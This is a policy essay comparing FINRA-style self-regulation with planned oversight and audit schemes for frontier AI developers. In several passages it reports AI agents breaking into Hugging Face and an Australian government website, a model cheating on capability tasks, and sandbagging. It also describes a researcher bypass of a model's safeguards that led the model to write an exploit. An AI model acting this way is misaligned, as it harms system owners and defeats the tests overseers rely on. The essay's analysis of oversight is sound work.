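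The law firm Eversheds Sutherland, which counts cases differently, reports a fall from 552 in 2024 to 431 in 2025, although fines rose from $59m to $75m (ThinkAdvisor, 2026). FINRA ordered 10 fines of at least $1m in 2025, down from 15 the year before, according to InvestmentNews' *FINRA last year continued its decline in regulatory actions against broker-dealers*. Chief Investment Officer's *FINRA Enforcement Cases Fell in 2025, While Settlement Volume Rose* gives several possible reasons for the fall in cases: investors complain less when markets rise, there are fewer firms to punish, and FINRA may now prefer to have firms fix less serious problems without punishing them.

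The split between small and large firms is more worrying. Since 2020, actions against small firms (150 brokers or fewer) have risen by more than 90 percent, while those against large firms have fallen by about 32 percent, according to InvestmentNews' *Small B-Ds still get plenty of FINRA’s ire* (2026). Executives at small firms have long complained that FINRA picks on them because they lack the money and influence to fight back. If they are right, FINRA fails the fourth test, whether a body punishes the members it depends on. But large firms may have improved their compliance departments, or small ones may have moved into riskier business. To settle the question, someone would have to inspect a random sample of firms of each size and compare the results with FINRA's.

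FINRA does act against sizeable firms, though not always severely. A&O Shearman's *FINRA Fines Brokerage Firm $4.2 Million* (2026) describes a brokerage that opened millions of accounts a year and allegedly approved more than 120,000 of them without good reason to believe it knew who the customers were. More than 50 customers had sent a photo of scenery instead of identification. One account set off nearly 13,000 alerts for possible market manipulation over about 18 months before the firm properly investigated. The firm paid $4.2m without admitting or denying the findings, and agreed to fix its controls and hire an independent consultant.

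Even if the fine had covered only the unverified accounts, it would have been $35 per account. A brokerage that saw an even chance of being caught would have expected to pay $17.50 per account. If it earned more than that by growing faster than its compliance staff, the fine alone would not have deterred it. FINRA can impose very large penalties, but L in the compliance condition is the penalty a firm expects, which it can estimate from what other firms have paid.

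### Madoff and Stanford

Two enormous frauds went on for years at FINRA member firms. Bernard Madoff ran a brokerage alongside an investment advisory business that paid old clients with new clients' money. Allen Stanford's brokerage sold billions of dollars of certificates of deposit, supposedly safe savings products, from his bank in Antigua. In 2009 a special committee of FINRA's board reviewed how FINRA's examiners had dealt with both firms.

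The committee found that FINRA's predecessor had received credible warnings about Stanford's certificates from at least five sources between 2003 and 2005. Staff doubted they had authority to investigate, because a bank's certificate of deposit may not legally be a security. FINRA had no authority over Madoff's advisory business, but the committee concluded that examiners inspecting his brokerage had found facts they should have pursued.

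In Stanford's case, the body did not follow up after people told it about the problem. Both men also benefited from the limits of FINRA's authority. A firm that knows what its inspector may examine can keep its misconduct outside that area, much as a company can leave its riskiest work out of a certificate's scope.

Madoff was also prominent in the industry and a former chairman of the Nasdaq stock market, which FINRA's predecessor had owned. This may have made examiners less suspicious of him. But the SEC, which had authority over the advisory business and was not run by brokers, also failed to uncover the fraud despite repeated warnings, so the public agency and the private body both missed the problem, as they had at Davis-Besse. Steele (2026), in *Financial Crises Teach Us*, argues from the history of financial regulation that a self-regulatory organisation can be only part of a regulatory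 system. The Madoff case supports him, but it also shows that adding a government agency does not guarantee that anyone will act on a warning.

### Erased complaints

FINRA runs BrokerCheck, a free website where customers can look up a broker's disciplinary record and past complaints. This publicity is itself a penalty, since a broker with several complaints may struggle to attract clients. But brokers can ask to have complaints erased. Most ask FINRA's arbitrators, and FINRA's rules then require a court order directing the removal. InvestmentNews' *Federal court blocks advisor's direct lawsuit against FINRA over BrokerCheck complaints* describes a broker who tried to skip arbitration and sue FINRA directly to remove six disputes. The judge dismissed his case. In *McBride v. Financial Industry Regulatory Authority* (2026), another judge, in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia,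 held that no federal law authorises such a suit.

Some complaints are false or name the wrong broker, so a fair system needs a way to remove them. But the arbitrators may hear only one side. A customer who has already settled has little reason to argue that the complaint should stay, and FINRA's member firms share the broker's interest in a clean record.

In *Deleting Misconduct* (2021), Colleen Honigsberg and Matthew Jacob tested whether the erased complaints were baseless by looking at how the brokers who had them removed behaved afterwards. Those brokers were 3.3 times as likely as the average broker to commit new misconduct, when the rates should have been about the same if the complaints were baseless. The gap suggests that the erased records contained information customers could have used, although it does not show that any particular complaint was true, because some brokers may have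 riskier clients. FINRA tightened its procedures in 2023, after the period the study covers, so the problem may now be smaller.

### Whether a private body may expel a member

FINRA and Alpine Securities, a brokerage in Salt Lake City, are in a long legal fight over FINRA's power to expel members. AltsWire's *Court Dismisses Alpine’s Constitutional Challenge to FINRA Authority* sets out the history. In 2019 FINRA accused Alpine of charging customers unreasonable fees and misusing their assets. A FINRA panel found against the firm in March 2022, ordered its expulsion and told it to repay more than $2.3m and stop the conduct. Alpine appealed within FINRA and sued FINRA in October 2022. In April 2023, while the appeal was pending, FINRA began a faster proceeding to expel the firm. It alleged that Alpine had committed more than 35,000 violations of the order to stop the conduct and had charged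 customers more than $4m in unreasonable fees and commissions.

Alpine argued that this speed was unconstitutional. Under American law, a private organisation cannot exercise government power unless an accountable public agency has the final word. The SEC can review FINRA's penalties, but an expulsion could take effect before that review. In November 2024 the federal appeals court in Washington barred FINRA from expelling Alpine until the SEC had a chance to review the decision. Immediate expulsion would force the firm to close, and a later ruling in its favour could not undo that, according to the Yale Journal on Regulation. The court did not extend this reasoning to fines, which the SEC can reverse afterwards.

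FINRA changed its rules so that an expedited expulsion cannot take effect before SEC review. But in June 2025 the Supreme Court declined to hear Alpine's broader challenge, which left FINRA's structure intact, according to Carlton Fields' *US Supreme Court Denies Alpine’s Petition Challenging Constitutionality of FINRA Enforcement*. FINRA's internal appeal body has also upheld some of the panel's findings and expelled the firm.

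In April 2026 a federal judge, Beryl Howell, dismissed the rest of Alpine's lawsuit. She ruled for FINRA on seven of eight claims and held that the last, about the right to a jury trial, had to go directly to an appeals court, as Bloomberg Law's *Finra Gets Brokers’ Challenge to Enforcement Power Tossed* (2026) reports. Howell reasoned that FINRA is a private body controlled by the SEC, which can review its penalties and rewrite any of its rules. Financial Planning's *Alpine to appeal latest defeat in challenge of FINRA's constitutionality* reports that the firm plans to appeal. Corso's *Justices Urged To Hear Case Targeting FINRA Enforcement* (2026) reports that another broker has asked the Supreme Court to consider whether FINRA may impose fines through its internal procedure.

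So FINRA's legal power to punish depends on the SEC's oversight, which also corrects FINRA's mistakes. Dochtor Kennedy, a lawyer who represents brokers, told Financial Planning that the SEC's review is "symbolic at best" because it relies on a record FINRA compiled. Yet the SEC once threw out $1.6m in fines against Scottsdale Capital Advisors, Alpine's sister company, and three of its officers, and lifted a lifetime ban on its founder. The Wealth Advisor's *SEC Rebukes FINRA On $1.6 Million Broker Fine* reports that the firm's lawyers called this "extremely rare". That rarity could mean that FINRA is usually right or that the SEC usually defers to it.

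Prior review should not overload the SEC, since FINRA expels only a handful of firms a year. Delay is the bigger problem. FINRA first charged Alpine in 2019, and the two were still in court seven years later. A firm that discounts future money by 10 percent a year would treat a $10m loss seven years away as a loss of about $5m today, and it can keep earning in the meantime. Faster review by the SEC would protect members from unfair expulsion without giving them years of extra business.

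The table compares the two bodies. INPO's members have lent it influence that they could in principle withdraw, while FINRA's authority rests on law.

| | INPO | FINRA |
|---|---|---|
| Source of detection | Visits by its own staff and employees of other utilities; data from plants | Examinations, market surveillance, complaints and compelled testimony |
| Who sees the result | The utility, other chief executives and insurers, but not the public | The public, except for informal actions and complaints that brokers have had erased |
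| Largest penalty | Disgrace among peers and loss of membership; no fines | Expulsion from the securities industry |
| Cost of exit | Probably insurance, as well as standing with other operators; lower for firms that have not yet built a reactor | The firm's brokerage business |
| Public backstop | The NRC, which can fine a utility or close its plant | The SEC, which can reverse FINRA's penalties, change its rules and bring its own cases |

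## The bodies planned for frontier AI developers

Several plans for overseeing frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, borrow from FINRA. None had produced a working body by early December 2026. The companies had instead made a growing number of voluntary promises.

### Promises before the summer of 2026

Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023 to work on AI safety and common standards. By July 2026 xAI was the only major frontier developer outside it, according to TechCentral. The Forum is closest to a trade association. Members can agree on good practice there, but the Forum does not certify models or punish members.

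In 2023, the White House also obtained promises from AI companies, including to test models before release and to protect model weights, the trained numbers needed to run a model. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang et al., 2025) scored 16 companies on whether their public disclosures showed that they had kept these promises. The average company earned just over half of the available marks, and companies scored especially badly on protecting weights. A low score does not prove that a company broke a promise, because it may have done the work without describing it, and no company wants to publish details of its security. But customers and legislators could not tell which low-scoring companies had kept their promises.

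A company can also withdraw a promise. In February 2026, Anthropic revised its safety policy and removed a pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. The change is understandable, because a developer that pauses alone may only lose ground to less careful competitors. But it also shows that a company's own pledge does little to bind it once the pledge becomes hard to keep.

The government also tests models by agreement with developers. The Department of Commerce's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) agreed in May 2026 with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test their models before release, as RTTNews' *U.S. Government Steps Up AI Oversight With New Testing Agreements* reports. CAISI can tell a developer what it found, but it has no power of its own to stop a release.

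### The June shutdown

In June 2026 the government showed that it could also stop a model through export controls. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, imposed them on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 days after their launch. Researchers at Amazon had got around one of Fable 5's safeguards. By Anthropic's account, they simply asked the model to read some code and fix its flaws, and it identified vulnerabilities and in one case wrote code to exploit them. Anthropic replied that less capable rival models could do the same, but it had to disable both models worldwide. It restored access two weeks later, after a negotiation that it said had no rules or protocol.

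OpenAI also made significant changes to its Sol model at the government's request before releasing it. Both companies called the government's actions excessive, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026).

The episode gave developers a reason to want a regulator, because they wanted to know in advance what the government would object to. A body designed for that purpose could be useful, since a published test is fairer than a sudden order, but it would not necessarily be good at catching its members' violations.

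On 4 August the White House reviewed a framework for evaluating models with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others, then refused to publish it (Forlini, 2026, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*). Smaller AI companies were unhappy about the secrecy, according to *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026). Companies that have not seen the framework cannot prepare to be evaluated under it, and outsiders cannot check whether the companies that reviewed it meet its requirements.

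### Hassabis's framework

In mid-July, Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body that AI companies would fund and the US government would oversee. Most of its board members would be independent technical experts, serving alongside representatives of industry, government and open-source developers. The body would test models for dangerous abilities in hacking and biology, and for deception and other risks that arise when models act on their own.

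At first, companies would voluntarily share their models "up to 30 days before release". Once the tests proved effective, developers could deploy a frontier model in the United States only if it passed them. The rule would cover foreign models and open models, which anyone can download, but would exempt start-ups and academic systems.

The voluntary and compulsory stages would affect a developer with something to hide very differently. In the voluntary stage, the developer could decline the review. It could also hand the model over two days before launch, because "up to 30 days" sets no minimum. Hassabis told Axios that he expected companies to take part because being tested would be prestigious. But a company would get that prestige for having an important model, whether or not the model did well. Like the early Responsible Care badge, the prestige would reward joining more than performance.

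In the compulsory stage, a developer, like a broker in FINRA, could avoid the body only by giving up the American market. The framework's strength therefore depends on the move to this stage, which only the government can make. Hassabis wrote that it "could quickly follow", but did not set a date or say who would decide that the tests were good enough.

An independent majority on the board would make a cover-up less likely but would not rule one out. The accounting firms did not choose the members of the Public Oversight Board, yet they blocked an inquiry by refusing to pay for it. A compulsory levy would prevent this, but the framework does not say whether the companies could withhold funding.

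Hassabis also left open how an American body would compel Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Zhipu AI to submit their models. Open models pose a further problem because nobody can recall the weights once a developer has published them. A regulator can tell a broker to stop trading, but punishing the developer of an open model that turns out to be dangerous after release will not remove the copies.

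Under the framework, the US government would also keep its power to impose export controls, and it could still act outside the agreed tests, as it did in June.

Hassabis wanted the body operating by the end of 2026. He gave up running Google's AI work in August, is now DeepMind's chair, and will spend more time on policy, according to The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026).

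### The Treasury's plan

Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, helped develop a similar plan within the government. It would create an independent AI regulator that reports to the SEC, as FINRA does. In July the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, was reviewing the plan, and President Trump had not yet seen it, according to Claims Journal.

Under the plan, Wall Street firms, which feared AI-assisted hacking, would have helped the AI companies set safety standards. A bank would bear part of the harm from a weak rule and, unlike the residents near a chemical plant, can afford experts. Banks would therefore be good critics of a lax standard on hacking, but they would have less reason to insist on a strict standard for biological weapons, because most of the victims would not be their customers.

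The SEC's role was unclear, as were the AI regulator's funding and the tests it would run. The SEC can correct FINRA because it has authority over brokers and decades of experience with their business. It has no comparable expertise in judging whether an AI model can help someone make a pathogen. Putting the SEC above an AI regulator would copy FINRA's structure, but the SEC would lack the knowledge it needs to correct the regulator.

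The White House drafted an executive order for a public-private AI regulator. *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李), a Chinese account of reporting by The Information, attributes the order's failure to public opposition from Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) says the order did not win enough support inside the administration. The two explanations are compatible. The White House then told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on standards among themselves before the government got further involved.

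### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

The Information's *Inside the AI Industry’s Behind-the-Scenes Push to Police Itself* reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had been discussing a standards body before Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called in September for AI companies to coordinate on testing and auditing. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working on one, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Nine days later, The Information reported its provisional name, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA).

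李 describes four functions for SAFA. It would support outside testing of models before release, write rules for reporting safety and security incidents, spell out how developers should carry out their existing safety promises, and set up a system for qualifying independent auditors.

Turning old promises into precise requirements may be the most valuable of these. An auditor can do little with a pledge to act responsibly, but can check whether a company tested a model for a listed set of abilities and kept the results. However, the three companies would be defining their own promises, and could require only what they already do.

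The plan to qualify auditors would make SAFA an accreditor as well as a standard-setter. A list of qualified auditors would do little to stop companies from shopping for a lenient one unless someone independent controlled the list and assigned auditors to companies. No public account of the plan identifies who would choose or pay the auditor.

The planners had also not decided whether SAFA should test models itself, or how it would divide the work with CAISI, which already runs tests. Some members of the working group wanted SAFA to add its own because they doubted that CAISI had enough resources to test increasingly complex models. As with INPO and the NRC, two sets of tests would be a much better check if neither body relied on the other's results.

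Membership is another open question. Meta and many open-source developers were not expected to face the first round of evaluations, though SAFA's standards could apply to them once their models were capable enough. SAFA would set the benchmarks that determine which models need evaluation, so its founders would be choosing a threshold that affects their competitors. A low threshold would burden small companies most, and a high one would let a capable rival avoid the tests.

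The people discussed for chief executive, chair and scientific adviser included politicians, investors and researchers. Among them were Sriram Krishnan, who had advised the Trump White House on AI; Arati Prabhakar, who had run President Biden's science office; and Condoleezza Rice, a secretary of state under President George W. Bush. ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026) reports that the companies had approached Krishnan and Prabhakar. According to 李, nobody had formally contacted some of the others, and some may no longer be under consideration.

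The possible scientific advisers show how hard it is to find informed outsiders. Beth Barnes runs METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models and might want SAFA's approval as an auditor. Paul Christiano advises CAISI and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. Both know the subject well. Disqualifying everyone with such ties would leave few candidates, but SAFA would need rules about when an adviser must stay out of a decision.

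The larger problem is SAFA's small membership. Suppose its three founders split a $60m budget equally and, as in the earlier examples, exposure of a cover-up would cost SAFA $50m. Losing one founder would cost it $20m a year, so a board that looked only one year ahead would punish a founder only if the chance of exposure was above 40 percent. A board that looked further ahead would set a higher threshold, because it would count more years of lost funding.

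A government agency overseeing SAFA could raise that chance, but the current plan has none. The companies first wanted federal oversight but gave it up when the executive order stalled. They modelled SAFA on FINRA, but membership would not be compulsory, and no agency would oversee it as the SEC oversees FINRA. Stan notes that SAFA's enforcement powers have not been set out, so it is not yet clear whether it could fine or expel a member.

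The companies hoped to launch SAFA between the end of 2026 and early 2027. No established outlet confirmed a report in early October that it had already started, and in early December SAFA still appeared to be a plan.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", also called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* quotes its four layers of control:

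- Each company monitors its models during training and deployment, including for hacking, biological and chemical risks and for models that break into systems in unintended ways.
- An internal team checks that these controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
- An independent committee of the company's board receives the reports and makes sure that the company acts on them.

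The first layer covers some failures that a check just before release would miss. For example, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and code, during a safety test. A body that saw models only in the month before launch might never have examined that test.

Under the Accord's text, each company polices itself and hires its own auditor, and the companies' only joint activity is regular meetings about standards and best practice. The companies have therefore made parallel promises without a self-regulatory body behind them, although Trump told reporters that they were "going to be policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*).

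Trump also called the Accord "morally binding". National Law Review points out that the Accord creates no penalties and names no agency to supervise it. It does not specify who counts as an independent auditor or what the auditor must test, and a company need not publish the results. The Accord therefore shares the main weaknesses of Gujarat's old audit system, including the lack of back-checks.

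The board committee is the strongest part of the design because directors can overrule a manager who wants to launch a model too early. The second layer needs that support. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* cites a New York Times report that OpenAI ignored security concerns its staff had raised months before the Hugging Face attack. A committee that hears such warnings directly could act on them. But directors answer to the company, and the Accord, unlike Braithwaite's enforced self-regulation, does not require anyone to tell a government agency when managers overrule the inspectors.

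On 3 December the signatories met members of the administration's AI task force and agreed on dates, according to CNA. By 31 December 2026 each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for implementing its internal controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum standards for those controls. The companies "will aim" to have their board committees meet by then to review compliance.

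The dates make the Accord easier to check, because an outsider can ask in January whether a company has hired an auditor. But the auditors may start a month before there is a minimum standard to audit against, and the companies write that standard themselves. An auditor with a strong reputation could use the month to insist on a demanding standard, though one worried about keeping the client probably would not.

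### Whether the FTC could enforce a promise

The Accord might have some legal force despite being voluntary. The Cato Institute, which broadly supports the Accord, notes that public commitments could let agencies such as the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) punish companies that break them. American law forbids deceptive business practices, and the FTC has often treated a broken public promise about privacy as deception. An AI company that falsely told its customers an independent auditor had approved its controls would be taking a serious risk.

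Vague promises are harder to enforce. The FTC would have to show that a statement misled people about something that mattered to them. It could easily show that a company had no auditor on 1 January, but to show that the company's controls were not "robust", it would have to win an argument between experts over a word the Accord does not define. A company could also announce that it no longer accepted the Accord. It would get bad publicity, but withdrawing openly would not deceive anyone about what it will do in future.

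The penalty for a first offence may also be small. The FTC's first case against a company for deception usually ends in an order to stop, and large fines come if the company breaks the order. Facebook's $5bn penalty in 2019, for example, was for allegedly violating a 2012 order. Such an order could still matter a great deal to a frontier developer, because it would turn a voluntary promise into a duty with penalties attached. But the order comes only after someone detects the first violation and the FTC chooses to pursue it.

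It is uncertain whether the FTC would make that choice. Duball observes that when Trump listed the agencies that would deal with bad actors, he named the Department of Justice, the FBI and the CIA but not the FTC. The Cato Institute has the opposite worry, that a government with no defined role under the Accord could punish companies however it liked, including through export controls. It also asks whether a clean audit would protect a company from a lawsuit. If so, companies would have even more reason to seek a lenient auditor.

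Private lawsuits could add some pressure. The Cato Institute suggests courts might come to treat the Accord's controls as the standard of care for every frontier developer, including those that never signed. A company without an auditor would then find it harder to argue that it had been careful. This could take years, and it would help only people who had already been harmed and could prove the cause.

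### More pledges, and some binding rules

Companies can also choose which promises to make. In November, 10 of them, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Mistral and the Canadian developer Cohere, joined six governments in signing the "Paris call for AI safety and security". They agreed to permit some independent testing, give early warnings and shut systems down when things go wrong. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* notes that Google, Meta and the American and Chinese governments did not sign, and that it is unclear how anyone will enforce the pledge.

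On 4 December, executives from six large technology companies attended the launch of the Dumfries House Principles at Buckingham Palace. The principles assign developers "a proportionate responsibility for foreseeable harms", but The National reports that they are not meant to shape a future regulatory system. Signing such documents adds to a company's promises without making it more likely to face a penalty.

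On 10 November, Australia's government went further, saying it would pass a law requiring frontier developers that operate there to maintain security controls, manage serious risks, allow independent evaluation and report incidents rapidly. A new regulator could impose "significant penalties". According to Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), there was no draft law, start date or definition of which companies the law would cover.

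An OpenAI agent infiltrated an Australian government health website, and the government judged the disclosure of the incident inadequate. The government accepted a review's 18 recommendations, including that it consider requiring companies to report such incidents within a fixed time and explore legal protection for those who report. Piper Alderman notes that the announced plan does not address limits on how officials may use the information in an incident report. Without such limits, a company may describe an incident as briefly as it can.

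A developer can also escape a national law by leaving the country, and it has reason to leave if complying costs more than its business there is worth. The same rules in the United States would be much harder to escape. But Australia could require reports that regulators elsewhere would read, so its law might raise a developer's chance of being exposed well beyond the Australian market.

California legislators have considered using private inspectors under public control. AB 1405, from 2025, proposed that AI auditors enrol with a state agency. SB 813, as introduced the same year, would have let the state's attorney general approve private bodies to certify AI systems, and would have given certified developers some protection in lawsuits. That protection would give developers a reason to seek certification voluntarily and to fear losing it. But it would also attract the developers most likely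 to be sued, and a lax certifier would make them harder to sue while they remained dangerous.

### Who should hold the authority

By late July the heads of the leading AI companies mostly agreed that the federal government should regulate them, but disagreed about who should do it. Satya Nadella of Microsoft, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI all praised Hassabis's framework, though Musk called it only a good starting point. An industry-funded body could pay for scarce experts and computing power, which CAISI reportedly struggles to do. It could also revise its tests faster than Congress can revise a law.

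Amodei preferred a federal agency like the one that regulates aviation, with legal power to block unsafe models. On 1 December he wrote that September's voluntary steps were not enough and that only law could ensure every company complied, according to El Balad's *أوبن إيه آي" و"أنثروبيك" تدعوان إلى وضع ضوابط لتطوير نماذج الذكاء الاصطناعي*. He wanted the law to require risk assessments, tests, audits and full access for independent evaluators, and to limit how fast companies develop models, to keep AI systems from improving themselves ever faster. He described these as minimum requirements that would add to existing law.

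Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman argued the same day for flexible common standards, partly so that careful companies would not lose out to others. This is a good argument for a shared rule, but a voluntary one may fail for the same reason. If five companies agree to slow down and only four do, the fifth gains on all four. The agreement makes cheating more profitable, so it needs better detection and larger penalties than a company's private pledge does.

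An agency with legal powers could impose them, since a developer could not resign from it and would not fund it. The June shutdown is the best argument against giving such an agency too much discretion. The R Street Institute, a think tank, called the export-control order "a standing policy tool" that the government could use against any company it found inconvenient. A law could reduce that danger by stating the tests in advance and letting a company appeal, but Congress was deadlocked on AI and Trump opposed new legislation. Krishnan, the White House adviser whom SAFA's founders later approached, said there would be no equivalent of the Food and Drug Administration for AI.

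Unlike the other company heads, Zuckerberg rejected industry-wide coordination and argued that each company should make its own products safe. His signature on the Accord is consistent with this view, because the Accord leaves each company in charge of its own controls. He told reporters that the Accord was only a start. His approach avoids the danger that large companies will use a common body against small ones, but the public has to trust each company's account of itself.

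Some people in the industry fear that SAFA will become a barrier to entry and shut open-source developers out of writing the standards, according to 李. The Cato Institute similarly complains that smaller and future companies had no say in the Accord. Such complaints become stronger, and an antitrust suit more likely, if compliance becomes a condition of doing business. Publishing the standards and giving outsiders votes on them would reduce both problems.

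Cato supports letting companies choose their auditors without government licensing, because licensing can be slow and can limit competition among auditors. The evidence from Gujarat and from bond ratings weighs against letting companies choose. A regulator could avoid slow licensing by accepting any auditor who passed a published test and then assigning auditors at random.

Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, doubts that any voluntary scheme will work. TechCentral quotes him as saying that international bodies on money laundering and banking succeeded because breaking their rules carried real penalties. He also warns that a process limited to the companies would solve their problems while giving governments an excuse to do nothing. Someone who had taken part in the Frontier Model Forum's work made a similar point about SAFA, saying that companies and policymakers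 sometimes respond to public concern by founding an organisation.

The table sets the main schemes against the four tests. "Undecided" means that the planners had not announced a decision by early December 2026.

| Scheme and status | Detects violations | Reports them truthfully | Punishes them | Acts against a developer it depends on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI agreements (operating, voluntary) | Tests models before release | Testers work for the government | No power of its own to block a release | Needs no dues from developers, but needs their consent to test |
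| Hassabis's framework (proposed, July 2026) | Tests up to 30 days before release | Independent majority on the board; publication undecided | Nothing at first; later, no US release without a pass | Undecided; developers would fund it |
| Treasury plan (under review in July 2026, not adopted) | Undecided | Undecided | Undecided | SEC above it, with an undecided role |
| SAFA (planned, no confirmed launch) | Incident reports and outside tests; its own testing undecided | Would qualify auditors; who picks and pays them undecided | Undecided | Doubtful, with three founders and no government agency above it |
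| White House Accord (signed, September 2026) | Internal monitoring and an external auditor | Company hires the auditor; no duty to publish | No penalties, though the FTC might act | No common body; each company checks itself |
| Paris call (signed, November 2026) | Some independent testing | Companies promise to disclose risks | Undecided | No common body |
| Australian law (announced, November 2026) | Independent evaluation and compulsory incident reports | Incident reports go to the government; protection for candour undecided | "Significant penalties", amounts undecided | Public regulator, but developers could leave the country |
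| Federal agency (Amodei's proposal, June 2026) | Compulsory tests and audits | Full access for independent evaluators | Could block unsafe models | Needs no consent from developers, but is open to political pressure |

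## How an audit of frontier AI developers would have to be built

The companies that signed the White House Accord promised to hire external auditors by the end of 2026, but the Accord does not define what the auditors must examine. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, warns that two developers could both keep this promise with assessments of very different rigour. She runs a firm that sells AI assurance and would gain from rules that require more of it, but the gap she describes is real. Much of the audit chain would carry over to AI from other industries, but access, measurement and secrecy are the hardest parts to copy.

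### What the auditor examines

The first step is to set a rule, and what it should require depends on what the auditor examines. The auditor can test a model, for example to see whether it helps people break into computers. The auditor can also inspect the company's controls, such as who may copy a model's weights or approve its release, or check whether the company kept its promises.

Existing audit methods apply most easily to checking whether an AI developer kept its promises. Financial auditors routinely compare records with stated requirements, and someone who knows little about neural networks can establish whether a company ran a test before it launched a model. But companies write these promises themselves and can withdraw them. Existing methods also apply to inspecting a developer's controls, but a company can have excellent controls and still choose to accept a lot of risk. Testing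 a model comes closest to what the public cares about, but it is also the task auditors can learn the least about from other industries.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues that auditors should examine the whole company. An audit can make what the paper calls an "abstraction error" when it is right about one system but misleads readers about the company that built it. The auditor may have seen only the best-behaved of the company's many models. Parts that are safe separately may be dangerous together, as when a company connects a well-behaved chatbot to tools that let it act on its own. Or a company may protect its public product well but leave the model's weights exposed to thieves, who could then run the model without its safeguards.

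The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 supports auditing developers' internal models as well as their products. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) estimate that about 95 percent of the agents involved were copies of an internal research model. OpenAI told them it had not intended the model for production, so an auditor who examined only OpenAI's products would not have seen it.

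Auditing a whole company is a very large task. Brundage and colleagues want audits to cover deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, information security, and social harms such as addiction to AI. A small team covering all of these areas will examine most of them only briefly.

The Council on Foreign Relations proposes that AI companies pay for shared testing tools but not fund the people who define what "safe" and "tested" mean. This would stop members from writing rules they already meet, but it leaves open who would fund the rule-writers.

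### Getting in

Unlike a pollution auditor, who can take a sample beside a chimney, an AI auditor can access a model only through systems that the developer controls, and may not know that a particular model exists. The Council on Foreign Relations notes that developers currently grant access at their own discretion, under a non-disclosure agreement and one release at a time.

At a minimum, auditors need to be able to send a model many questions and read its answers. Brundage and colleagues also want them to have access to a version without safeguards, which shows what could happen if the safeguards failed. For more confidence, auditors would examine the model's internal workings, read the company's incident reports, meeting notes and decision logs, and interview staff. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR, a non-profit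 evaluator, wants incident investigators to have still more access, so that they can run every model involved, read complete transcripts and search the training data for similar behaviour.

Auditors could look for undisclosed models by comparing the company's use of computing power with the work it reports. A large block of unexplained computing might be an undisclosed training run. This tracking is technically difficult, so less thorough audits would have to take the company's word that it had disclosed all its models.

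When a developer withholds evidence without an adequate reason, the auditor should draw an adverse conclusion and report it, as financial auditors do. Otherwise, a developer could get a better report by hiding the worst evidence.

Developers also have legitimate reasons to restrict access. They worry that evaluators working inside their offices could take proprietary information to rivals, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. Companies planning a merger handle a similar problem with "clean rooms", where a small team can study secret files but cannot remove them. AI auditors could work in a similar room on the developer's premises, using monitored computers. The room should also prevent the developer from watching the tests, since the developer could then train its next model to pass them.

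### Measuring something nobody has agreed how to measure

Gujarat's auditors could compare soot emissions with a legal limit, but AI auditors have no equivalent standard. The Council on Foreign Relations concludes that there is no settled science of frontier assessment. Benchmarks become useless once models reach the top scores, and testers often don't report how uncertain their results are. Earlier tests treated models as chatbots, according to OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026). An agent that works for hours with software tools may do much better or worse depending on which tools the tester provides.

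When METR (2026) tried to estimate how long a task OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol could complete, the answer depended heavily on how METR detected and treated the model's cheating. Counting a cheat as a success makes the model look more capable than counting it as a failure. A developer could therefore get a better result by finding an auditor whose honest methods happen to suit its model, even if no auditor were lenient.

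A clean test result is also weak evidence when the behaviour is rare. Suppose a model attempts something forbidden once in every 10,000 tasks. An auditor who runs 1,000 tests has about a 90 percent chance of seeing no attempt. If the company then gives the model a million tasks a day, it should expect about 100 attempts daily. A model may also hide an ability by performing badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging.

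An AI model is easier to back-check than a chimney in one respect, because the developer can save an exact copy of it. A plant's emissions can change in the ten days between two inspections, but a second auditor can repeat the tests on a saved model months later. A large disagreement between the two auditors is therefore more likely to come from the testing than it would be at a plant. The self-regulatory body would have to require developers to keep these copies, along with the settings and tools that the first auditor used.

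### Models that change after the audit

A saved copy of a model is of little use to auditors if customers get a different version. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it had fixed a problem with GPT-5.5's safeguards against hacking, but that the British government's AI Security Institute could not properly test the final configuration. The public therefore had only OpenAI's word that the fix worked.

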